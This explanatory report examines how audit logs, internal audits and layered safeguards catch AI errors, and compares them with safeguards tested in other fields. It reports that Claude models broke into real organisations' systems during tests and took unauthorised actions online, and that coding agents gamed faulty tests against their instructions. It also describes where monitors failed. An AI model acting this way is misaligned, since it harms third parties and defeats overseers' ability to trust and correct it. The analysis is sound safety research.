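The comparison covers few companies, and they were not chosen at random, so the three named companies might have improved anyway. Still, the size of the change and the contrast with Amazon and Kairos make it likely that the audit contributed. It also benefited from conditions that Local Law 144 does not guarantee. The auditors chose their own target, used the same test on every product, and published results that any customer could compare. Each company could also fix the fault in its own software, whereas an employer usually buys its hiring tool from a vendor.

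### Redress, investigation and deterrence

Prompt correction is arguably too narrow a test of logs and audits. A record may also help an injured person get compensation, help investigators work out what went wrong, or make people more careful because they expect someone to check. The evidence for these benefits is uneven.

The best-supported use of audit logs is investigation. Anthropic's first report on the break-ins described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the simulation. Researchers tested that explanation by restarting models from particular points in the stored transcripts, changing the evidence in front of them and observing what they did. Stronger hints that the environment was real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that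 its models had reasoned in a biased and reckless way, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Without detailed transcripts, the company could not have run these experiments, and its milder first explanation might have gone uncorrected.

The argument that logs help with redress rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. An organisation can't compensate people it can't identify, and a log lets it find them. Anthropic used its transcripts to identify and notify the organisations that Claude had broken into. The insurer could use its log to find everyone it had refused under the old exclusion. But having a log doesn't give the insurer a reason to reopen claims that nobody has complained about, and customers can't use records they don't know about. The Philadelphia and Medicare cases don't test how well logs support compensation, because the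 known harms were a false report that nobody acted on and a security breach with no identified individual victims.

There is good experimental evidence that audits deter misconduct, but it comes from a setting without AI. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. The villages knew about the audits beforehand, and officials faced a public reading of the results. Employers under Local Law 144 had much less to fear, because fines were small and the enforcing department had found one violation. The experiment also involved people who could anticipate being caught, so it is weak support for the idea that a log will make an AI agent behave better. A log might make the agent's developers more careful, though,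 if they expect someone to read it.

### Internal audit at AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced models could do some of this checking themselves. An internal audit team works inside an organisation but reports directly to its board, so the managers it examines can't easily suppress its findings. Most large banks and listed companies have one. Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve AI developers, and seven earned nothing for internal audit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that outside checks made up for this. Developers commission tests of particular model capabilities and obtain security certificates, but these rarely cover company-wide controls or the risks of using a powerful model internally before release. Both the police tip and the Medicare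 breach happened during companies' internal tests.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of a model's behaviour from audits of the systems around it and of the people who make decisions about it. Tests of a model go out of date fastest. The paper cites a pace of one major release roughly every 110 days, at which an annual audit would miss about two releases in three. Logging, access controls and escalation rules change more slowly, so findings about them stay useful longer and cost less to obtain. Auditors can also examine these controls in live use, for instance by checking whether the logs capture the interactions that matter.

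Internal auditors need access to sensitive information, which creates a security risk, and frequent audits take time from the safety staff they are meant to help. Auditors may also struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company still run by its founder. Gomez and colleagues analyse design choices but do not report results from a developer that has tried them. Their paper therefore supports internal audit as a sensible arrangement but does not show that it works. An audit team could start with an incident the company already knows about and measure how long each step took, from the first record to the repair. In the Medicare case, the public got that timeline only after an Australian senator asked for the documents.

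## Do several weak controls add up to a strong one?

Two controls that each miss half of an AI system's errors will usually catch more together than either catches alone. How much more depends on whether they miss the same errors. Their joint miss rate is 25% only if their misses are unrelated, which people often assume. In the best-known test of that assumption, which involved 27 computer programs, joint failures were about ten times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

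### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's protections against accidents to a row of Swiss cheese slices. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that protection fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes line up and a danger passes through every slice. At the insurer, the guardrail is one slice and the claims handler is another.

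The picture illustrates defence in depth, the practice of using several protections so that people stay safe when some protections fail. Nuclear plants, for example, combine reliable equipment with surveillance and emergency plans. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to the principle when they describe their approach to AI safety (Dung and Mai, 2025, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*).

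Dung and Mai use simple arithmetic to show the appeal of combining weak protections. A single protection that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time leave a chance of one in ten billion, if they fail independently and disaster requires all ten to fail. But if the same conditions defeat all ten, the chance of disaster is still 10%, ten times higher than with the single better protection.

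People who multiply the failure rates assume that the holes are in unrelated places, which Reason's picture doesn't imply. Reason also wrote about latent conditions, such as understaffing or poor equipment, that weaken an organisation's defences long before an accident. One such condition can easily open holes in several slices at once.

### How to calculate the joint miss rate

Let *g* be the chance that the guardrail misses a particular error and *r* the chance that the reviewer misses it. Both vary because some errors are harder to catch than others. Their averages over all errors, *G* and *R*, are the two controls' overall miss rates.

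Assume, generously, that the controls act independently on any given error, so the chance that both miss it is *g* × *r*. The joint miss rate is the average of *g* × *r* over all errors. To compare it with *G* × *R*, we need the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. It is the average of (*g* − *G*)(*r* − *R*). Multiplying out the brackets gives

average of *gr* − *GR* − *GR* + *GR*, which equals the average of *gr* − *GR*.

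Rearranging this gives the result:

**joint miss rate = *G* × *R* + covariance of *g* and *r***

Multiplying the two miss rates is therefore correct only if the covariance is zero. If the errors that are hard for the guardrail to catch are also hard for the reviewer to catch, the covariance is positive and more errors get through than the product predicts.

Suppose the insurer's guardrail and reviewer each miss half of all errors, and the AI system makes 200 errors a month. If the covariance is zero, the joint miss rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and 50 errors get through. Now suppose that 100 of the errors are easy and 100 are hard, and that each control misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each still misses half of all errors, but the result is very different:

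| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system makes | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| The guardrail misses | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| The reviewer then misses | 1 | 81 | 82 |

The formula gives the same answer. The product is (0.1 − 0.5) × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.16 for an easy error and (0.9 − 0.5) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16 for a hard one. The covariance is their average, 0.16, so the joint miss rate is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and 41% of 200 is 82.

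The reviewer catches only 18 of the 100 errors that the guardrail lets through, because the guardrail has already caught most of the easy ones. The reviewer would catch 50% of a representative set of errors, but that rate would badly overstate what it adds behind this guardrail.

Each added layer of the same kind catches few of the hard errors. A third control with the same miss rates would leave 73 errors a month. Ten such controls would leave about 35, while multiplication would predict one every five months.

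The gap depends on how much difficulty varies. If each control missed 30% of the easy errors and 70% of the hard ones, 58 would get through, which isn't much worse than 50. The covariance can also be negative. If the reviewer missed 90% of the errors that are easy for the guardrail and only 10% of the hard ones, just 18 would get through. An insurer that knows only the two average miss rates can't tell which case applies.

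### Twenty-seven programs for one task

This result comes from research on software for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the technique to 1978. Engineers hoped that teams that did not communicate would make unrelated mistakes.

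Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that programs written by teams working entirely independently fail independently only if every input is equally hard to handle. Otherwise, one program's failure on an input is a sign that the input is difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. In their model, both programs come from the same pool of possible programs, so *g* and *r* are identical and the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative.

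The effect can be very large when failures are rare. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give an invented example with five possible inputs, one of which occurs 99% of the time and never causes a failure. A typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Multiplying the failure rates of two such programs gives a joint failure rate of 0.0034%, but the true rate is 0.37%, about 110 times as high, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

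*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

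Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 cases, judging from the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The preliminary analysis found that all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching is an unlikely explanation. Some programmers had made the same mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, they checked for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line.

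Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. An obvious objection is that students wrote the programs and that none was much over 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson had already replied in the original paper that companies would probably duplicate only small, critical parts of a system, and that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had written a program that shared several faults with others. They limited their conclusion to the one application they tested and did not claim that N-version programming does not work.

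Littlewood and colleagues report that, across every possible group of three programs in Knight and Leveson's data, majority voting was on average ten times as reliable as a single program. Some groups were still considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee a gain for any one system. Shared failures made the average gain much smaller than multiplying the programs' failure probabilities would predict, but it was still substantial.

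### Choosing checks that fail on different cases

If two controls share weaknesses because they work in the same way, an organisation can try to make them work differently. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods. A problem that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so the model replaces the variance with a covariance, which can in theory be negative. Two programs would then fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

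The same mathematics applies to people and tools that look for errors in a single system, which is closer to the insurer's position. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied it to an experiment with two simulated railway signalling programs. Psychologists had seeded each program with eight real faults from earlier fieldwork. They then trained some students to read the code and others to test how the program behaved. After exclusions, 27 code checkers and 36 testers remained. From the share of each group that missed each fault, the researchers calculated the share of faults that different pairs would leave behind:

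| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, by multiplication | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A mixed pair did better than two people doing the same job, even though the code checkers were better on average than the testers. For two code checkers on the first program, multiplying their individual miss rates would have predicted a joint miss rate of 17%, but the actual rate was 23.5%. For mixed pairs, the predicted rate was almost right on the first program and too high on the second. The type of fault explains part of the difference. Code checkers missed 70% of the faults that involved the labels for train routes, while testers missed 29%. On the other faults, code checkers missed 33% and testers missed 55%.

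The experiment used only sixteen faults and a group of students, which is a small basis for general advice, and nobody in it worked in pairs. Still, the calculation suggests that the insurer in the earlier example chose a poor remedy for its wrongly refused fire claim. A second handler who reads the same screen as the first will tend to miss the same errors, while someone who phones a sample of customers to ask what happened would probably miss different ones.

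Organisations can't safely assume that different methods will produce a negative covariance, or even a small one. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that the level of dependence has to be measured. They also saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application at the time.

### Shared failures in AI systems

Language models have made it easy to produce several versions of a program, and Shape of Code reports that people have started experimenting with this. It is also easy to add checks, since a developer can ask one model to review another's work. The students had different teachers, but the two models may have learned from similar data or be copies of the same model, in which case they may well find the same cases hard.

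Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who saw a dangerous command during a coding session, allows a rough estimate of how much a person and an automated check tend to miss the same commands. The check missed about 11% of the commands, or roughly 116 of 1,053. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if the two failed independently, they should have refused about 16 of those 116, but they refused 6. Putting the testers behind the check would therefore have lowered the miss rate from 11% to about 10.4%, rather than the 9.5% expected from multiplying the two miss rates. The counts are small, but they fit the pattern in the insurer example, where what gets past the first control is harder than average for the second to catch.

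Dung and Mai examined whether alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend, fail under the same conditions. They compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. One technique trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and another uses a second model's ratings instead. One condition is that safety reduces performance so much that developers won't accept the loss. Another is a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, which could defeat several techniques at once if all of them were designed for weaker systems.

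They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions, although the overlap varies a good deal. If they are right, a developer that uses several such techniques faces more risk than the number of techniques suggests. But their analysis is theoretical and includes no measured failure rates, and two techniques vulnerable to the same condition may not both fail when it arises. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and other checks on a finished system, so it provides little direct evidence about guardrails or reviewers.

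Measurement would be difficult for the catastrophic failures that concern Dung and Mai. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, because nobody can run enough tests. They also thought the other arguments for independence were too weak for engineers to assume it. Measurement is easier for the insurer, which has 200 errors a month to learn from.

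AI agents can also influence one another directly. In Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, but some cheated by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

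Some of the cheating came instead from an instruction the agents shared. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, but 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence, included only in the teams' instructions, that told agents their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A company that gives all its agents the same flawed instruction could therefore get the same misconduct from many of them at once, even if they never communicate.

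The study is about teammates doing the same job, not about agents that check others' work. A checking agent has different instructions and may have been trained to look for cheating. The results give a developer a reason to test whether its checker becomes more lenient after reading a record of accepted cheats, but they don't show that it would.

### One false assumption behind several safeguards

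The four incidents in which Claude broke into outside organisations' systems show how one false assumption can undermine several safeguards. Anthropic reports that all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. Everyone involved assumed that the test environment had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open.

The isolation was one safeguard, and other decisions depended on it. Anthropic ran the models without the cyberattack safeguards that its public versions have. This is standard in tests of what a model can do, and it seems reasonable if the model can't reach anything real. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access but didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. That omission would also have mattered much less in a closed environment.

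The false assumption also affected Claude's own restraint. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but concluded that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network. An internal research model concluded it was working on a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, though Anthropic's reruns suggest that this was partly luck. The assumption does not excuse everything, since Claude Mythos 5 continued despite strong evidence that its surroundings were real.

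Anthropic later tested whether other controls would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers that accompany its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two. New monitors that can stop an action as it happens also caught this behaviour reliably. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because they in effect inherited the model's false assumption.

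These are a company's tests of its own controls on incidents it already knew about, so they may overstate how well the controls work. But they suggest that the layers did not have to fail together. Anthropic had switched some of them off in a setting where people thought another layer made them unnecessary. It now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without the cyber safeguards. It believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

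In a separate incident in August, according to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, again without the cyber safeguards, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Better isolation would not have helped, because the testers wanted the model to have internet access.

### When another layer makes things worse

The formula for the joint miss rate assumes that adding a control leaves the others unchanged. If so, a new layer can't let more errors through. But people react to new layers, and the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that their reactions can outweigh the benefit.

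Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, examined proposals to put more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan argued that extra guards can backfire in three ways. One of the guards may be working with the attackers, each guard may become less alert because others are on duty, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

Sagan illustrated the second problem with a model in which a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently, two of them are 84% effective together, five are 56% effective, and six are 0% effective.

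Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this collapse depends on the chosen numbers. If each new guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the force's overall effectiveness peaks at about 92% and then declines slowly. With a 5% reduction, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any realistic number of guards. More guards might even make each one braver, because people who expect to lose a fight tend to run away. Bunn said no public data showed which curve was right, and recommended measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers.

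Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan later described his exchange with Bunn as "more theoretical" and said it had made them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats. The argument therefore shows that an extra layer can do harm, but it does not establish that extra layers usually do.

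For the insurer, the danger is greatest when the new layer is weak and people rely on it heavily. Suppose a handler working alone catches half of the 200 errors, so 100 reach customers. The insurer then adds a second reader who catches 10% of the rest. If the first handler relaxes a little and catches only 40%, 120 errors reach the second reader and 108 reach customers, eight more than before the second reader was added. A drop of about six percentage points in the first handler's catch rate is enough to cancel the second reader's contribution. Automation bias could have the same effect if the new layer were a filter.

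The insurer could also cause this decline even if everyone works as hard as before. Bunn cites interviews suggesting that some nuclear plants, when told to provide more guards, made guards work longer hours and weakened background checks. If the insurer orders a second reading of every draft but hires nobody, its handlers have half as much time for each reading.

Designers may also accept a weaker control when it is one of several. Knight and Leveson describe arguments that if several versions of a program vote on the output, each can be less reliable than a single program would need to be. One proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment refuted.

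Extra layers also add false alarms. Suppose a filter catches half of the errors and flags 5% of correct drafts, and the insurer adds a second filter with the same rates. If the two share the easy and hard errors in the earlier example, the second filter catches 18 more errors a month. If its false alarms are independent of the first filter's, it also flags about 466 more correct drafts, or 26 for each extra error. At ten minutes a draft, reviewing the additional flagged drafts would take about 80 hours a month and find at most 18 errors. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may also start to dismiss the real ones.

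Each layer takes time and money even when it raises no alarm. Of the 35 IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, six said that reducing risk made their product less cost-efficient, for example because checks needed extra computation. Four worried about delays building up as they added components, and seven worried about errors building up in the same way.

The last danger is false assurance. An insurer that multiplies its two miss rates will believe that 25% of errors get through, when the true figure in the example is 41%. Relying on the lower figure, it might double the number of claims the AI system handles. It would then expect to send 100 wrong letters a month, as many as before it added the reviewer, but would send 164. Both controls would still work as well as before, but the insurer would have expanded the system based on an estimate that nobody had checked.

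### What an imperfect second layer is worth

The insurer still has reason to keep its reviewer. If the guardrail and the volume of claims stay the same, the reviewer cuts the number of wrong letters from 100 to 82. Those 18 customers avoid a wrong decision whether or not the two controls are statistically independent. If the harm is serious, an 18% reduction could easily justify the reviewer's salary. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, who have no single technique reliable enough to use alone.

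A better objection is that organisations tend to choose the second layer by its overall catch rate, when they should look at its catch rate on the errors the first layer misses. Suppose the insurer replaced its reviewer with a check that catches only 20% of all errors but is equally likely to catch easy and hard ones. This check looks far worse than the reviewer, who catches half. But it would catch 20 of the 100 errors that get past the guardrail, so 80 would reach customers instead of 82.

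Dung and Mai draw a similar conclusion for research, and suggest that developers should often favour techniques that fail in unusual ways over techniques that fail less often. But a check can be so unreliable that being different doesn't make up for it. Littlewood and colleagues show that a very different but unreliable second program can be worse than another one written by the best available method.

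Some shared failures have an obvious cause that the insurer can remove without any statistics. Suppose 60 of the month's wrong drafts apply the exclusion that the insurer dropped in February. If neither the guardrail nor the handler has the current policy wording, both will miss all 60, and so will a third control that works from the same documents. Giving the handler the current wording would probably help more than adding another reader. To find less obvious overlaps, the insurer has to measure what each layer catches that the others miss.

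## What happened when other fields tested their standard safeguards?

Hospitals and computer security researchers have tested several safeguards that most people in their fields considered obviously sensible. Phishing training helped only slightly. Deaths nearly halved after eight hospitals introduced a surgical checklist, but barely changed when a whole Canadian province did the same. Forced password changes often failed to keep out an attacker who knew the old password, and the US standards body now forbids them in its guidelines. Some controls did better. Companies that reduced the ways into their networks and updated their software promptly had fewer security incidents.

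### Phishing training

A phishing email tries to trick its reader into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show anyone who clicks a page of advice on spotting real ones. This training is plausible because people get the lesson just after making the mistake. Early laboratory studies found that it worked, and the US health department recommends monthly phishing exercises for medium and large healthcare organisations.

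*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare provider. The provider divided them into five groups and sent them one fake phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, people who clicked got training, either a page to read or interactive questions. In the fifth, they saw only an error message.

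The training groups clicked less often, by 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over the ten emails, about 12.0% of people in those groups clicked, compared with 13.8% in the untrained group. After adjusting for the choice of email and other factors, training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). The benefit is probably real but small.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December could see its click rate fall sharply and wrongly credit the training. Ho and colleagues could rule this out because their untrained group got the same emails. They suspect some earlier studies reported larger benefits because those studies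 had no untrained group.

Poor delivery may explain much of the weak result. Only people who clicked got any training, about 10% of staff in a typical month. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Employees who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking again than those who started one but didn't finish. But people chose whether to finish, and the ones who did may have been more careful to begin with. The trial is therefore strong evidence about training as employers usually deliver it, but weaker evidence about what better training could achieve.

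Results from another organisation were worse. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun's *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company, which found that this kind of training did not make people more resistant to phishing and could make them more susceptible. Training helped a little in a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024). But according to Ho and colleagues, it helped no more than emails warning of consequences for people who failed again, so the benefit may have come mostly from the reminder.

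The 2021 experiment also found that letting employees report suspicious emails worked. The company detected new phishing campaigns quickly, the extra work was manageable, and employees kept reporting over the long term. Reporting can succeed where training fails because it needs only a few people among thousands to recognise the email and warn the rest.

Ho and colleagues advise organisations to spend on technical protection instead, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. But employers also run training to satisfy regulators and insurers, so a hospital convinced by the trial might still have to keep its programme.

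### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist requires the team to confirm details aloud at three points in an operation, including the patient's identity, where to cut and the number of sponges used. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients treated before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Each hospital had a local project leader, staff training and a full-time data collector.

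The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% with the surgical safety checklist. Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, said there should be "no time wasted" in introducing checklists, according to Harvard's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). Four countries had already started national programmes. *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* reports that Britain's patient safety agency told all hospitals in England and Wales to adopt the checklist by February 2010.

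From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals during three months before and three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
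| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Evidence of use | All six tracked safety steps done for 34% of patients, then 57% | Large community hospitals reported using it in 92% to 100% of operations |

Ontario's fall in deaths could have been due to chance, since the results are consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the checklist caused the measured fall, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months, which would easily justify a few minutes per operation. Checklists as Ontario's hospitals used them are therefore very unlikely to have halved deaths, but the study doesn't show that they are useless.

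One explanation is that teams filled in the form without properly doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, made this criticism in an editorial published with the study (described in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*). In Ontario, a coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, typically recorded whether the team had completed the checklist. But a team can complete a checklist and still miss a step. In the 2009 study, even with trained staff and researchers collecting data, only 57% of patients got all six of the steps the researchers tracked. A completion rate of nearly 100% is therefore weak evidence that the checks took place. Ontario's published rates were also from 2013, about three years after most of the hospitals had introduced the checklist.

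Another explanation is that the first study overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements could have contributed. It also recorded only about 90 deaths, and the fall in the death rate at the four hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, could have been chance. Ontario's data included many low-risk operations, such as eye surgery, which left less room for improvement, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. Even among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could also have been chance.

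Critics in Toronto attacked the Ontario study's method and conclusions in a response published by Longwoods, a healthcare publisher, and warned that the study's publication could harm patients. Two of them had led the Toronto part of the 2009 study. The Ontario researchers subtitled their 2014 follow-up, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, "Overpromised or Underdelivered?" Their data can't settle that question, because nobody systematically observed the operating rooms. They note that studies which combined the checklist with team training found larger benefits. This fits the idea that checklists help when they get a team to talk, although the training may have helped by itself.

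*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a later review of 25 studies, found benefits from the checklist in some studies but not in others. Hospitals kept using it, which seems reasonable because it costs little and may save lives. But patients could learn little about their safety from Ontario's compliance rates.

### Forced password changes

Many organisations used to make people change their passwords every few months to lock out anyone who had secretly learned the old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) noted in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* that this had been standard practice for over 25 years, but they knew of no earlier attempt to measure whether it worked.

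The researchers obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required users to change their passwords every three months. They recovered about 60% of the passwords. For 7,752 accounts, they knew at least one earlier password and tested whether an attacker could use it to work out a later one. People often made tiny changes, such as replacing "tar!heel1" with "tar!heel2". An attacker with a stolen file of scrambled passwords, which allows unlimited guesses, would have found the later password for 41% of these accounts, in under three seconds each on average. An attacker guessing on the login page would have succeeded for 17%, with fewer than five guesses on average.

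These figures may be too high for passwords in general, because the researchers could study only accounts where they had already cracked a password. The forced change also defeated this attack in more than half of the accounts. The researchers could not tell whether forced changes led people to choose weaker passwords, because they had no data from a similar system that let people keep theirs. In 2016 the chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, cited interviews and surveys suggesting that forced changes did have this effect, but acknowledged that nobody had done a controlled study.

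In 2009 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said that password expiry helped against some kinds of break-in but not others. By 2017 it was advising against routine changes, explaining that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon, and that their predictable changes give a false sense of security. NIST's 2025 *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* forbids periodic changes but still requires a new password when there is evidence that someone has compromised the old one. It also requires protections including a limit on failed guesses and a check against lists of common and stolen passwords.

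NIST removed the rule without a trial showing that organisations had fewer break-ins after dropping it. It had evidence that the rule often failed, and good reasons to think it made passwords worse. That seems enough to drop a control that inconveniences every user, especially when other protections can work better.

Even so, the ban came 15 years after the North Carolina study, and news of it spread slowly. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, Hickford (2024) told NIST that many security professionals Hickford had worked with still believed NIST recommended regular password changes. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a standards body can reverse its advice without changing what organisations do. NIST writes these guidelines for federal agencies, so private companies are free to keep the old rule.

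### Controls that went with fewer incidents

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies that compared real organisations' security controls with later outcomes, such as infections or insurance claims. Two measures consistently had the best results. The first was reducing the "attack surface", the parts of a network that an attacker can reach, for example by switching off unneeded services. The second was installing security updates quickly.

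Some of the differences were large. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that "hardened" their systems in this way were 5.58 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The insurer Coalition found that companies running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to claim.

Results for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, depended on what researchers measured. A Microsoft study found that it cut the risk of an attacker taking over an individual account by 99%. But in Marsh's study of whole organisations, of the 11 controls tested, it had the weakest link to fewer claims. Both results could be right, because a company may protect most accounts but leave a few open, and Marsh's clients may face attackers skilled enough to get round the second check. An organisation therefore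 can't assume that a control will work as well across the whole business as it does on single accounts.

Backups gave a similar result. Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays, and victims with backups were about as likely to pay as those without. Victims that could recover their data paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for those that could not. That difference is unsurprising, but it shows why an auditor should ask for a test restoration instead of a copy of the backup policy. Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control.

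None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, so well-run companies may have both better controls and fewer incidents. In Marsh's figures, for example, security training had a stronger link to fewer claims than multi-factor authentication did, but Ho and colleagues' randomised trial found little benefit from phishing training. The studies measured different outcomes, and security training covers more than phishing, but one would also expect this pattern if careful companies train their staff and have fewer incidents for other reasons.

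The case for updates and a smaller attack surface is stronger, because several studies using different data agree and because an attacker can't use a flaw that the company has fixed or reach a service it has switched off. However, both authors were affiliated with Coalition, whose data they used, and many of the industry studies gave few details of their methods. But the top-ranked measures are routine maintenance, not products that an insurer or security company could easily sell.

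Some organisations have begun to choose controls based on this kind of evidence. CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes how a research centre at Indiana University used systematic studies to help design the state's security assessments for local governments.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

These cases are not a random sample of safeguards. Researchers tend to test controls that somebody already doubts, and surprising results get more attention, so nobody can use the cases to estimate how many AI controls would fail a test.

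The comparison fits human review best. A claims handler can approve a draft without reading it, much as a surgical team can complete a form without doing the checks. A handler who skims the training on AI errors will learn as little as the hospital staff who closed the page. The comparison fits guardrails less well because software applies the same check to every draft it receives. A guardrail in use is therefore more likely to be used properly, although somebody can still configure it badly or leave some drafts out.

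The biggest difference is how fast AI systems change. At least 14 months passed between the last fake email at UC San Diego Health and the publication of the trial. The results probably still applied, because the employees and the tricks that fooled them had not changed much. At the pace Gomez and colleagues cite, an AI developer would release about four new models in that time. Each could make different errors from the one before or, as in Shire and Kim's tests, disrupt an unchanged guardrail. An insurer that waited for a similar study could get results for a system it no longer used.

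Computer security has a milder version of this problem. Woods and Seymour left out studies from before 2017 because ransomware and other changes might have made them irrelevant, but they point out that updates and attack surface reduction have been around for decades. Evidence about some AI controls may last in the same way. A payment limit in the insurer's own software works the same whichever model requests the payment, whereas the catch rate of a filter or a claims handler depends on the errors the current model makes.

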